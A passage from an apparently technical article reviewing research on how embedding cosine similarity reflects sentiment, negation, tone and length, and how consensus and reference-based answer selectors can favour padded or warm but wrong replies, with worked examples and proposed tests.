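The way an encoder is used also matters. Jina-v5-small, one of the eleven, can produce embeddings for search or for classification with the same weights. Switching from search to classification raised its MAP on SST-2 from 63.2 to 73.8, but its AAG rose only from 0.039 to 0.043. A small network that Moghadasi trained on the search embeddings raised the MAP to 85.1. Moghadasi concludes that the original training objective, more than the choice of mode, keeps cosine similarity from reflecting sentiment. However, the comparison covers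 only one encoder, and it is uneven because the added network learned from 4,000 sentiment labels for this task.

### Adding sentiment to the similarity score

The added network, or head, takes a finished embedding and outputs 128 numbers. It is trained contrastively, much as encoders are, but it learns to produce similar outputs for texts with the same sentiment label. The encoder doesn't change, and training takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

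With the head, the share of variance along the sentiment direction rose to between 85.5% and 96.7%, and MAP rose by 9.8 to 26.0 points, but the embeddings became worse at measuring general similarity. On STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, the rank correlation with human ratings (multiplied by 100) fell from 87.7 to 47.0 for E5-large and from 82.5 to 42.4 for Harrier-0.6B. When the head's output was joined to the original embedding, the correlations fell only to 75.7 and 78.1.

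A selector meant to ignore sentiment would do worse with this head. The head's output could still serve as a separate check of whether a candidate expresses the same sentiment as the reference. But the head was trained on film reviews, and a shop's refusal of a refund may not resemble a bad review. Moghadasi didn't compare the head with simpler methods, such as stretching the embedding along the probe's direction, so a neural network may not be necessary.

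The preprint reports other limits of the study. The main results cover two sets of English film reviews with only two labels, and the largest encoder tested had four billion parameters. The sentences are also much shorter than most chatbot answers.

### Independent evidence

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, also found that embeddings contain sentiment. They had a language model write pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, such as "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam", then trained a classifier on the vector entries that best distinguished the two versions. With embeddings from three language models, the classifier told positive from negative wording with 95% to 97% accuracy and negated from plain sentences with 93% to 94%. The sentences in each pair were otherwise the same, so a difference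 in topic can't explain these results. On unrelated sentence pairs, used as a control, accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

The evidence that cosine misses this information is more mixed. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe and a cosine method could identify which of 30 characters a chat model was playing from its internal vectors. The cosine method took a vote among the labels of the ten nearest vectors. They scored both methods by AUC, the chance that a member of a class ranks above a non-member, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached 0.97 and the cosine method 0.77. With the other two models they tested, the gaps were 0.18 and 0.23.

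For sentiment, however, the probe's advantage over cosine shrank to only 0.03 to 0.09 on single sentences from film reviews with five sentiment labels. Keeping only the directions the probe relied on improved the cosine method by 0.013 for one of the three models and made it worse for the other two.

The results of Sun and colleagues don't directly contradict those of Moghadasi, who tested sentence encoders and averaged over all pairs. A text's ten nearest neighbours can mostly share its sentiment even if the average similarity over thousands of pairs barely differs with sentiment. But a selector also depends on small differences among close texts, so the results of Sun and colleagues are a reason to test the encoder being used rather than assume its cosine similarity is unaffected by sentiment.

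### Why opposite statements get similar vectors

Moghadasi attributes the weak effect of sentiment to contrastive training. The related pairs in that training are typically a title and its article or a question and a page that answers it, so they share a subject. "This film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" have the same subject and structure, so an encoder that learned to match texts by subject would place them close together. This explanation is plausible, but Moghadasi didn't test it in the preprint by training an encoder on different pairs.

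An older explanation, described in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), is that text encoders learn what a word means from the words around it, which leaves them insensitive to negation and opposites. As a result, "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared negated sentences with paraphrases. People had rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning to the original sentence, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". One encoder, gte-base, gave the original a cosine similarity of 0.82 with this paraphrase and 0.94 with a negated version of itself. In almost a quarter of the close paraphrase pairs in the collection, the original was closer to its negation than to the paraphrase.

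The vectors contain information about negation. Cao gave more weight to the entries that helped separate paraphrases from negations and left the encoders unchanged. On a harder three-option test that mixed negation with opposites, average accuracy for eight encoders rose from 59% to 74% with 200 training examples. Weights learned from simpler negations raised accuracy on the same test by only about two points and lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point.

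*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found a similar pattern in encoders that match text with images. Adding "not" to a description moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score reflected that shift poorly.

### Shared words and reversed verdicts

A statement and its negation may have a high cosine similarity more because they share words than because embeddings can't represent negation. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separated word overlap from meaning. For each original sentence, it used variants that kept or reversed the meaning, each in a version with many shared words and a version with few.

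Cosine similarity closely tracked word overlap in all nine encoder set-ups. When the paraphrase and reversal groups had equal word overlap, the two strongest encoders still tended to rank paraphrases higher, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Several others scored above 0.80 on one of the two tasks, while the weakest did no better than chance. Each comparison had only ten pairs per group, so the exact figures are uncertain.

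In practice, a selector can't control how many words its candidates share with the reference. Frias also audited a working system that used cosine to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The system accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in a rule about participants with chest tightness, and the cosine between the two versions was 0.96. The system's cut-off of 0.60 was far too low to catch such changes, but Frias found that even the best cut-off would have done little better than chance.

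A selector that keeps the candidate closest to a reference can make the same mistake, even though it has no cut-off. If the reference is an approved reply that says "We can refund your kettle because you returned it within 30 days", a candidate that changes "can" to "can't" may score higher than a correct reply in different words.

Embedding similarity also separates opposing arguments poorly. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well encoders find arguments for or against a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results addressed the right claim but took the wrong side, even though the query stated which side to find. A system that ignored stance would get about 50% wrong if the collection had as many arguments for as against. Removing the stance word from the query changed its cosine similarity to wrong-side arguments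 by only 0.036 on average.

Further training on arguments for the opposite side cut this error to 2%, but the encoder then more often returned arguments that took the requested side of a different claim. On one validation set, the share of such arguments rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. This supports the view that training pairs determine how much stance affects similarity, and suggests that making an encoder more sensitive to stance can make it less precise about the subject.

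Cosine similarity can help predict agreement in some settings. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) used data from online discussions in which people voted on each other's statements, and found that participants were more likely to approve statements whose embeddings were close to those of their own statements. The paper cautions that this could happen because people who raise the same subjects often hold the same views. Answers in a single pool already share a subject, so that correlation would be of little help in predicting which of them agree.

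### How tone changes the score

The closest direct evidence on tone comes from document search. In *Writing Style Matters* (2024), Cao had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia passages in nine styles. Some were plain or formal; others were informal with emojis, energetic and positive, friendly with personal anecdotes, or expressive and full of metaphors. For each search query, Cao ranked the original passage and its nine rewrites by cosine similarity to the query.

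Most of the newer encoders ranked the original or a plain rewrite highest and the informal and emotional versions lowest. Length probably doesn't explain the low rank of the informal style with emojis, since those rewrites were about as long as the originals and still ranked below others of similar length. The positive, friendly and expressive versions were longer than the originals, so dilution may have lowered their rank. An anecdote also adds content unrelated to the query.

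Cao's second experiment partly avoids this problem by keeping the passages the same and rewriting the queries in the nine styles. Most encoders now ranked the informal passage first when the query was informal with emojis, and they similarly favored friendly passages when the query was friendly. Since the passages hadn't changed, length alone can't explain why the matching passages moved up. Shared emojis, slang or stock phrases might account for much of the change, but those are also part of how a text conveys tone.

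This suggests that a selector will tend to favour replies whose tone matches its reference, so a warm reply's chances could depend on whether the reference is warm or neutral. If a company chooses its reference replies from those that customers liked, and customers like warmth, the selector may favour warm replies even when they answer the question badly.

The strength of the effect depends on the encoder. Cao scored each encoder by multiplying the range of the styles' average ranks by their standard deviation; a higher score means a stronger bias toward certain styles. With the original queries, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 19.3 and LLM2Vec-Llama-2-7b scored 1.4. Two encoders built on the same language model, Mistral-7B, also differed greatly, which suggests that the later training is the main cause. Three encoders still ranked their usual top style highest when the style of the query changed.

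Cao also compared answers to the same question with a correct reference answer, which is very close to what a selector does. The answers came from four language models, and people had marked them all as correct. Most encoders still scored FlanT5's answers, which were short like the references, higher than those from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. In one example, the reference was the film title "Fifty Pills". FlanT5 gave only the title, while the others put it in a full sentence. The experiment shows that equally correct answers can get different scores because of their wording and length, but it provides little evidence about warmth.

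No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of tone on embedding similarity among answers to the same prompt. Such a test would rewrite each answer in warm, neutral and dismissive tones, keep its content and length fixed, and measure how its cosine similarity to a reference changes.

Some evidence also suggests that style influences ordinary encoders only weakly. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tested embeddings on 96 datasets in seven languages, with tasks such as recognising whether two texts have the same author. Encoders trained to capture meaning did consistently badly. This fits with *Writing Style Matters* if style has a noticeable effect only when the texts barely differ in content.

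### When every candidate has the same topic

The candidates in a pool all answer the same prompt, so they differ little in topic. Sentiment and tone can therefore account for a much larger share of the differences between them, even if they have little effect on similarity between texts in general.

A rough calculation shows how large the change could be. Suppose 80% of the variance among a model's answers lies between prompts and the other 20% lies between answers to the same prompt. If sentiment accounts for 4.3% of the total, as Moghadasi estimated for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, and all of that variation occurs within pools, its share there is

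$$\frac{0.043}{1 - 0.80} = 0.215$$

or 21.5%. The result depends heavily on the assumed 80%:

| Variance between prompts | Sentiment's share within a pool |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 21.5% |
| 90% | 43.0% |

This is inferred from assumptions, not measured. The 4.3% comes from film reviews, which people write to express an opinion, and answers to a factual question probably vary less in sentiment. Some of the variation would also lie between prompts, because complaints tend to get apologetic answers and birthday messages cheerful ones. If half of the variation lay between prompts, the 21.5% would fall to about 10.8%.

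Researchers could check the 80% with two averages. For vectors of length one, if *c_same* is the average cosine between answers to the same prompt and *c_diff* is the average between answers to different prompts, the share of variance between prompts is approximately

$$\frac{c_{same} - c_{diff}}{1 - c_{diff}}$$

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found average cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. If we also assume an average cosine of 0.10 between answers to different prompts, about 68% of the variance would lie between prompts. Real pools also contain answers that repeat the same idea, which raises the average within pools. An average of 0.82 would bring the between-prompt share to 80%, so the figure used in the calculation is plausible for some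 models and prompts.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected responses that could be used to measure how much of the variance in embeddings sentiment explains. Each of a large set of language models wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and the paper compared them by cosine similarity. Someone would need to label the sentiment of each response, subtract the average vector of its pool from its embedding, and calculate how much of the remaining variance the labels explain. Repeating this with warmth labels would give a separate figure for tone.

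## How the selection rule turns small differences into a choice

A selector keeps only one candidate, so a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity decides the outcome just as a lead of 0.3 would. Small effects of length or tone can therefore change which answer a user sees. How often this happens depends on the scoring rule, the number of candidates and how closely the score correlates with length or tone among the candidates.

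### Consensus selection as average similarity

The version of consensus selection that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the Radial Consensus Score (RCS), gives each candidate *i* an embedding *u_i* of length one and a weight *p_i*, and the weights add up to one. The centre *c* and the score are

$$c = \sum_i p_i u_i, \qquad RCS_i = \|u_i - c\|$$

and the candidate with the lowest score wins. The basic version gives every candidate the weight 1/N. Other versions give more weight to answers that occur often, to answers with a high average cosine to the pool, or to answers with a high probability under the language model.

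The rule has a simpler form. The squared distance is 1 + ‖*c*‖² − 2 *u_i* · *c*, and only the last term differs between candidates. With equal weights,

$$u_i \cdot c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos(u_i,u_j)$$

so the candidate nearest the centre is also the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the pool. The average includes the candidate's cosine with itself, which is always one and doesn't affect the order.

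This makes RCS a case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a general method that takes its name from decision theory. As *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes it, the method samples N texts, computes a utility *U* between each pair and keeps the text with the highest average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y'} U(y,y')$$

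If *U* is the cosine, this is the basic RCS. If *U* is one for identical answers and zero otherwise, it is majority voting, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) tested an embedding model as the utility, which it describes as probably new, and compared it with utilities based on language-model judges.

*U* determines what counts as agreement. Exact matching counts two candidates as agreeing only if they give the same answer, whereas cosine similarity can also count a shared opening apology towards their agreement.

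### When the centre is a good guide

Nguyen and colleagues prove two results about their rule, one of which covers very large pools. For this result, they assume that the candidates are independent draws from a single distribution and that their average vector points in a definite direction. As N grows, the centre of the pool converges on that direction, and the rule selects the candidate closest to it. For the versions weighted by cosine or probability, they also assume that the distribution is symmetrical around that direction, and for the probability version, that more central answers are more probable.

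The proof shows only that the selected candidate is the most central one, although the paper describes it as the correct one. If a model usually pads its replies or makes the same mistake, drawing more samples makes the rule more likely to select a typical padded or mistaken reply.

The other result covers a pool of ordinary size with two groups, *k* correct answers and N − *k* wrong ones. The average directions of the groups are an angle *θ* apart, and both groups are equally concentrated, which means that their expected vectors have the same length *ρ*. The margin is

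$$\Delta = \rho \, \sin(\theta/2) \, \frac{2k-N}{N}$$

and when it is positive, the paper gives the chance of selecting a correct answer as at least 1 − exp(−NΔ²/2). With equal weights, the correct answers must therefore be a majority.

The guarantee is weak for small pools. If seven of ten answers are correct, *ρ* is 0.9 and *θ* is 60°, the margin is 0.18 and the formula guarantees only a 15% chance of success. The actual chance could be far higher, but the proof doesn't establish that.

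Consensus also fails when wrong answers agree. *The Six Sigma Agent*, which groups outputs by embedding similarity and then takes a vote, assumes that wrong answers don't systematically agree, but results on the hardest questions in a medical benchmark study suggest otherwise. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found 107 questions that all twelve of their main models, which came from six companies, missed. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same answer. The answer key may sometimes be at fault, since a newer language model judged 65 of the 107 keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous. Even so, repeated samples from one model probably share more errors than these twelve models do.

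### How a padded minority can win

The assumption that both groups are equally concentrated could be false because of length. Padded replies often share stock phrases, while concise correct replies may have less wording in common. Some encoders also place long texts closer together than short ones.

Suppose a pool has four short correct answers and two padded wrong ones. Each short answer has a cosine of 0.5 with every other candidate. The padded answers have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the rest. The average similarities, including each candidate's cosine with itself, are

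$$\text{short: } \frac{1 + 5(0.5)}{6} = 0.583 \qquad \text{padded: } \frac{1 + 0.9 + 4(0.5)}{6} = 0.650$$

The rule selects a padded answer even though the short ones outnumber them two to one.

The centre of the pool is closer to the short answers as a group, with a cosine of 0.95 to the direction of their average and 0.86 to that of the padded pair. But the rule has to select an actual candidate. Each padded answer lies close to its group's average, while each short answer lies far from its group's, so the centre has a cosine of 0.84 with a padded answer and 0.75 with a short one.

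Several refinements make the problem worse. For example, one version of RCS weights the centre by average cosine, which widens the gap between the two kinds of answer from 0.067 to 0.081. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this version favours the tightest group whether or not that group is correct, and offer no guarantee for it in finite pools.

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, use a rule that gives close neighbours extra influence. If *S_ij* is the cosine between candidates *i* and *j*, the score is

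$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}$$

The selection rule is meant to stop outliers from pulling the choice away from the majority. In the example, it gives the short answers a score of 2.72 and the padded ones 3.38, so it selects a padded answer. An optional second step, Dynamic Top-K, estimates the size of the majority group by finding the largest drop in similarity as the group grows. It also selects a padded answer, because the largest drop comes right after the padded pair.

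| Score | Short, correct | Padded, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cosine (basic RCS) | 0.583 | 0.650 |
| Cosine-weighted centre | 0.580 | 0.661 |
| Exponential weighting | 2.72 | 3.38 |

Dividing the pool into groups before choosing can help. *ModeX* treats the candidates as a network in which similar texts have strong links. It splits the network in two where the links are weakest, keeps the larger part, and repeats this until no clean split remains. It then selects the candidate with the strongest links to the rest of its group. The original method measures links by shared words, but the same procedure works with cosine similarity.

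When the short answers have a cosine of exactly 0.5 with one another, the position of the first split is undetermined. If the cosine were 0.55 instead, the first split would separate the padded pair, and *ModeX* would keep the short answers. Average similarity would still select a padded one. *ModeX* avoids the padded answers only if they are a minority, because it keeps the larger group.

The example also depends on the short answers being quite different from one another. If the cosine similarity between them rises above 0.63, plain averaging selects one of them. Short factual answers in nearly identical words would easily pass that threshold, but full replies to a customer might not.

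### How consensus selectors perform

On short final answers, consensus selection by embedding often outperforms majority voting. On Qwen2.5-3B, voting averaged 51.6%, while basic RCS with MiniLM as the encoder averaged 57.0%. Across five models and five benchmarks, the advantage over voting was statistically significant in 15 of the 25 combinations.

Much of the advantage over exact-match voting comes from grouping equivalent answers written in different notation. In one physics question, six of ten samples gave the right frequency, γB, but no two wrote it the same way. Exact matching produced a ten-way tie, while the centre of the embeddings fell among the correct answers. Some of the ten strings also included leftover remarks such as "Wait, let me double-check", so cleaner extraction might have given voting part of the same gain.

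For three of the five models, however, the basic RCS did worse than greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at every step. The loss was small with Llama3.2-3B. RCS scored 57.1% against 63.1% for greedy decoding with Qwen2.5-7B, and 59.1% against 60.8% with Llama3.1-8B. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where Qwen2.5-7B got 88.3% with greedy decoding and 61.6% with RCS. The pool contained a correct answer for 94.6% of those problems, so RCS often chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available. Nguyen and colleagues point out that they sampled with considerable randomness and kept empty and garbled outputs.

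Small differences between versions of RCS should be interpreted cautiously. One version uses the medoid as its centre, which is the candidate that minimises squared distances to the others. With equal weights and vectors of length one, its formula selects the same candidate as the basic version's, except when there are ties. But the paper reports 55.6% for the medoid version and 57.0% for the basic version on Qwen2.5-3B. The difference may come from how the code handles ties or distances.

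Selectors that use the whole reasoning trace did much worse in the same experiments. On Qwen2.5-3B, Semantic Consensus Weighting, which adds up cosines between full traces, averaged 40.5%, and *ModeX* averaged 37.5%. The cosine-weighted version of RCS, which uses pairwise cosines between final answers, averaged 56.9%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute both low scores to embeddings of full traces being too similar. That can't fully explain the result for *ModeX*, which normally compares words instead of embeddings, though shared phrases could also make traces harder to distinguish by their words.

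*Semantic Self-Consistency* (2024) introduced Semantic Consensus Weighting and found that the method generally beat majority voting. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 59.4% to 65.4%. A companion method that weighted answers by their closeness to the centre was less reliable, scoring below majority voting in six of fifteen combinations of model and dataset.

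The two studies may disagree because they add up scores differently. The version Nguyen and colleagues describe adds scores only across identical reasoning paths. Sampled paths are rarely identical word for word, so most of the benefit of agreement between answers would disappear. The studies also used different models, and GPT-3.5 may have produced cleaner pools than the small models.

In its own tests with sixteen samples, *ModeX* raised a Qwen model's accuracy on competition maths from 71.0% to 78.0%, while a trained reward model reached 82.0%. The news summaries it selected were mostly concise, while those it rejected were often repetitive or wordy. This fits its similarity measure, which divides the number of words (or two- and three-word sequences) that two texts share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Padding in only one candidate increases the second number but not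 the first, so it lowers the score. Padding that many candidates share increases both numbers.

*ModeX* beat the reward model 34.3 to 33.5 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, but a selector that favors shared words has an advantage on that measure.

Oh and Lee provide the strongest evidence that ordinary encoders respond to more than the answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B write ten responses to each problem and compared the full responses using three kinds of embedding. The first came from an ordinary sentence encoder. The second came from the same encoder after further training to pull responses with the same final answer together and push the rest apart. The third came from a few extra tokens at the end of each response, whose embeddings they trained with the same objective.

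| Selection method on the MATH benchmark | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Single response | 39.4% |
| Ordinary encoder | 43.9% |
| Encoder trained on answer labels | 50.4% |
| Trained extra tokens | 52.6% |
| Majority vote on final answers | 52.5% |

The ordinary encoder captured about a third of the gain from voting, and training it on answer labels raised this to more than four-fifths. The training made little difference on open-ended questions and code. The experiment doesn't identify which irrelevant features affected the ordinary encoder's selections. Length seems unlikely to be the main one, because the encoder was an mpnet model, a type that showed almost no length effect in Liu and Shu's test.

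Finding the majority more reliably doesn't always produce better answers. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, which test for common misconceptions, Oh and Lee's method selected a majority answer from Llama 3.3 70B in 94.1% of cases. When asked to find the most consistent response, the language model itself selected a majority answer in only 86.5% of cases, but its choices were truthful more often (50.6% versus 48.8%).

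### Similarity to a reference

The accuracy of a reference selector depends on how well cosine similarity to the reference tracks correctness. Besta and colleagues compared pairs of texts that looked alike but differed greatly in meaning with pairs that looked different but meant the same. Embedding similarity separated the two groups with little or no overlap. They conclude that embedding similarity captures meaning regardless of length and style.

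The conclusion is too broad to apply to selection within a pool. The test shows that a large difference in meaning can outweigh a difference in style, but candidates for the same prompt often differ in only one detail. This was the case in the earlier physics test, where flawed copies scored higher than correct paraphrases.

CheckEmbed can also measure agreement between repeated answers without a reference. Identical padding in every answer would probably raise that measure too, making the answers look more reliable than they are.

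The medical study by Nananukul and Kejriwal is a larger test with current models. In one task, models answered questions without seeing the usual answer options. In another, they saw only the options and tried to reconstruct the question. A language model judged whether each output matched the reference, and the researchers checked its verdicts against MiniLM cosine similarities for 30,912 outputs per task.

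| | Free-text answers | Reconstructed questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reference length | 3.4 words | 82.0 words |
| Average cosine, accepted outputs | 0.695 | 0.571 |
| Average cosine, rejected outputs | 0.284 | 0.431 |
| AUC of cosine | 0.871 | 0.734 |
| AUC of word overlap | 0.835 | 0.631 |

Cosine similarity matched the judge's verdicts better for short answers than for long reconstructions, as measured by AUC. Length may not be the cause, because a reconstruction can describe a different patient from the original question and still test the same knowledge. The judge's verdicts on answers seem trustworthy, since an independent expert who reviewed 50 of them agreed with 49.

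An AUC that sounds high can still lead to poor selection. Suppose one correct candidate competes with nine wrong ones, and the scores of both kinds are normally distributed with the same spread. With an AUC of 0.871, the correct candidate scores highest about 54% of the time. With an AUC of 0.734, it scores highest about 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. Adding more wrong candidates makes it more likely that one of them gets a high score for an irrelevant reason.

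The study's AUCs also pool answers to many questions, and some questions may have produced higher cosines than others for both correct and incorrect answers. The AUCs therefore don't directly measure how well cosine would rank ten answers to the same question.

### Good exemplars minus bad ones

Adding bad exemplars seems a natural way to make a selector focus on quality. If *g* is the average embedding of the good exemplars and *b* that of the bad ones, the score of a candidate with embedding *u* is

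$$s(u) = u \cdot g - u \cdot b = u \cdot (g-b)$$

Subtracting *b* from *g* cancels whatever the two averages have in common. If every exemplar is about refunds, the refund part is the same in both averages and disappears. The remaining vector contains every consistent difference between the sets, including differences in tone and length.

Suppose correctness and warmth each have their own direction in the embedding space, at right angles to each other and to the topic direction. The table gives the size of each component.

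| | Topic | Correctness | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good exemplars (*g*) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bad exemplars (*b*) | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Difference (*g* − *b*) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Correct but curt candidate | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Wrong but warm candidate | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The correct candidate scores 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.02, and the wrong one scores +0.02. The selector chooses the wrong answer because warmth separates the exemplar sets more than correctness does.

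If the bad exemplars were as warm as the good ones, the warmth component would cancel along with the topic component, and the correct candidate would score +0.06 and the wrong one −0.06. Bad exemplars are therefore most useful when they match the good ones in tone and length and differ only in the fault the selector should detect.

In the extreme case where the sets differ only in sentiment, the score becomes a linear sentiment probe. It multiplies each entry of the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with weights that come from the difference between the average positive and average negative text. On the film reviews that Moghadasi used, the average positive text would score higher than the average negative text by twice the AAG. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, this gap is 0.058, which could easily determine the choice between candidates with nearly equal scores.

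Comparing candidates with good exemplars alone doesn't avoid the problem. All the candidates share a topic, so the topic component raises their scores about equally and barely changes their order. In the example, the wrong candidate still wins, by 0.73 to 0.71. Adding bad exemplars that are opposite to the good ones doubles that gap, but the choice reverses if the bad exemplars are matched to the good ones.

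Some implementations rescale *g* and *b* to length one before subtracting. If one set is more varied than the other, its average vector is shorter, so rescaling stretches it more and the topic no longer cancels exactly. This usually matters little within a pool, because the candidates share the topic.

### How much the choice amplifies a correlation

Even a weak correlation between score and length can noticeably lengthen the selected answers. Suppose the scores and lengths of independent candidates follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. If *Z* is a candidate's score in standard deviations above the average, its length is

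$$L = \mu + \sigma\left(rZ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E\right)$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of length, and *E* is random variation unrelated to the score. The selector keeps the candidate with the largest *Z*. Let *m_N* be the expected maximum of N independent standard normal numbers. The choice tells us nothing about *E*, which still averages zero, so the expected length of the selected answer is

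$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{selected}}] = \mu + r\,m_N\,\sigma$$

The table gives the shift in standard deviations of length.

| N | *m_N* | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

If replies average 120 words with a standard deviation of 40, a correlation of 0.3 between length and similarity score raises the average length of the selected reply to about 138 words with ten candidates and 150 with a hundred. The same formula applies to warmth ratings. A negative correlation makes the selected replies shorter or colder.

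Quality grows with the number of candidates in the same way as length. If the score has a correlation of 0.3 with both, selection raises both by the same number of standard deviations, however many candidates there are. Going from ten candidates to a hundred increases both shifts by 63%. A larger pool therefore produces longer answers, but the ratio of the quality shift to the length shift stays the same.

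The formula gives the total shift, including any length the answers need, so a shift alone doesn't prove that the selector is biased.

The correlation between score and length must be measured among candidates for the same prompt. Across different prompts, the two could be correlated merely because some questions need long answers and also produce high cosine similarities.

Length can strongly affect the choice even when its correlation with the score is close to zero. This could happen if the reference has 100 words, the candidates' lengths are spread evenly around 100, and the selector gives high scores to candidates near that length and low scores to shorter and longer ones. With consensus selection, the formula is only an approximation, because every candidate affects the centre and therefore the other candidates' scores.

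### Similarity as a training reward

Training on a similarity score can produce much larger shifts than selection. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, with a strength *β*. In the standard form of this objective, the ideal trained model produces each output *y* with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

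where *s* is the reward. Under the same normal model as before, the average length moves by *r σ_s*/*β* standard deviations, where *σ_s* is the standard deviation of the reward. The number *σ_s*/*β* takes the place of *m_N*.

Suppose the cosine reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 and *r* is 0.3. A penalty strength of 0.05 then gives a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, which is smaller than the shift from selecting among ten candidates. A penalty strength of 0.01 gives a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, and selection would need roughly two million candidates to match it. The normal distribution is unreliable that far from the average, but the comparison shows that training can produce a much larger shift than selecting from a pool of ordinary size.

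Training can also produce outputs that the original model almost never wrote, and the old correlation may not hold for them. In the style-transfer experiment by Liu, Agarwal and May, for example, some models ended up writing only empty or very short texts. A reward based on embedding similarity can therefore push length down as well as up, and checking the reward only on the original model's outputs could miss which way it pushes length later in training.

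## Testing a selector for length and sentiment effects

A developer can check a selector with four tests, run on a few hundred prompts of the kind it will handle. The tests need a saved pool of candidates for each prompt, the selector's score for every candidate, and labels marking the good candidates for at least some prompts. The first three tests use only this data. The fourth edits the candidates, which takes more work but gives the best evidence of whether length or sentiment causes the scores to change.

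### Comparing chosen answers with their pools

A selector's length effect can be measured as the length of the chosen answer minus the average length of that prompt's candidates, divided by the standard deviation of their lengths and averaged over all prompts. A selector that chose at random would average zero, with a standard error of 1/√P for P prompts. With 400 prompts the standard error is 0.05, which is small enough to detect a shift of 0.15. A correlation of only 0.1 between score and length causes a shift of that size when each prompt has ten candidates.

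Good answers may be longer than bad ones, so the test should also compute the same figure for the candidates labeled good. If these average 0.3 standard deviations above their pools, a sound selector should score between 0 (no better than chance) and 0.3 (always finding a good answer). A result of 0.7 or −0.4 points to a confound.

The average length of the chosen answers can hide a preference for answers about as long as the reference, so the test should also record the difference in length between each chosen answer and its reference. If length confounds the selector, the chosen answers will be closer to the reference's length than good answers usually are.

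The same calculation works for sentiment and warmth. These need separate ratings, because a refusal can be warm. People or a classifier can rate both, but a classifier might rate longer answers as warmer, so it's worth checking that adding neutral padding doesn't change its ratings.

### Selectors that see only length or tone

The next test measures how often the embedding selector picks the same candidate as each of six simple selectors that use only length or only warmth. The three length selectors pick the longest candidate, the shortest, and the one closest in length to the reference. The three warmth selectors pick the warmest candidate, the least warm, and the one closest in warmth to the reference.

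With ten candidates, two unrelated selectors agree on 10% of prompts. If score and length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the embedding selector and the longest-answer rule agree on about 20%. The standard error for 400 prompts is 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is easy to detect. A sound selector should agree with the longest-answer rule no more often than that rule picks the candidate people consider best. Agreement well above that rate suggests that the selector favors length more than quality explains.

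Selectors that use only length or sentiment also test whether the labels separate quality from those features. If picking the longest answer is almost as accurate as using the embedding selector, high accuracy on that test set is weak evidence that the embedding selector picks answers for their quality.

Machine translation researchers use a similar check. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three "sentinel" metrics, which are scoring models trained with only one input each: the translation, the source text or a reference translation. None of them can compare a translation with its source, so a fair evaluation should rank them low. The source-only and reference-only sentinels give every translation of a passage the same score, which makes them useless for choosing between candidates, but some ways of calculating a correlation can still make such metrics look informative.

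### Correlations within each prompt

Suppose a shop's chatbot gets one question about opening hours and another about its refund policy, and writes three replies to each.

| Question | Words in each reply | Similarity scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening hours | 20, 30, 40 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 |
| Refund policy | 120, 130, 140 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 |

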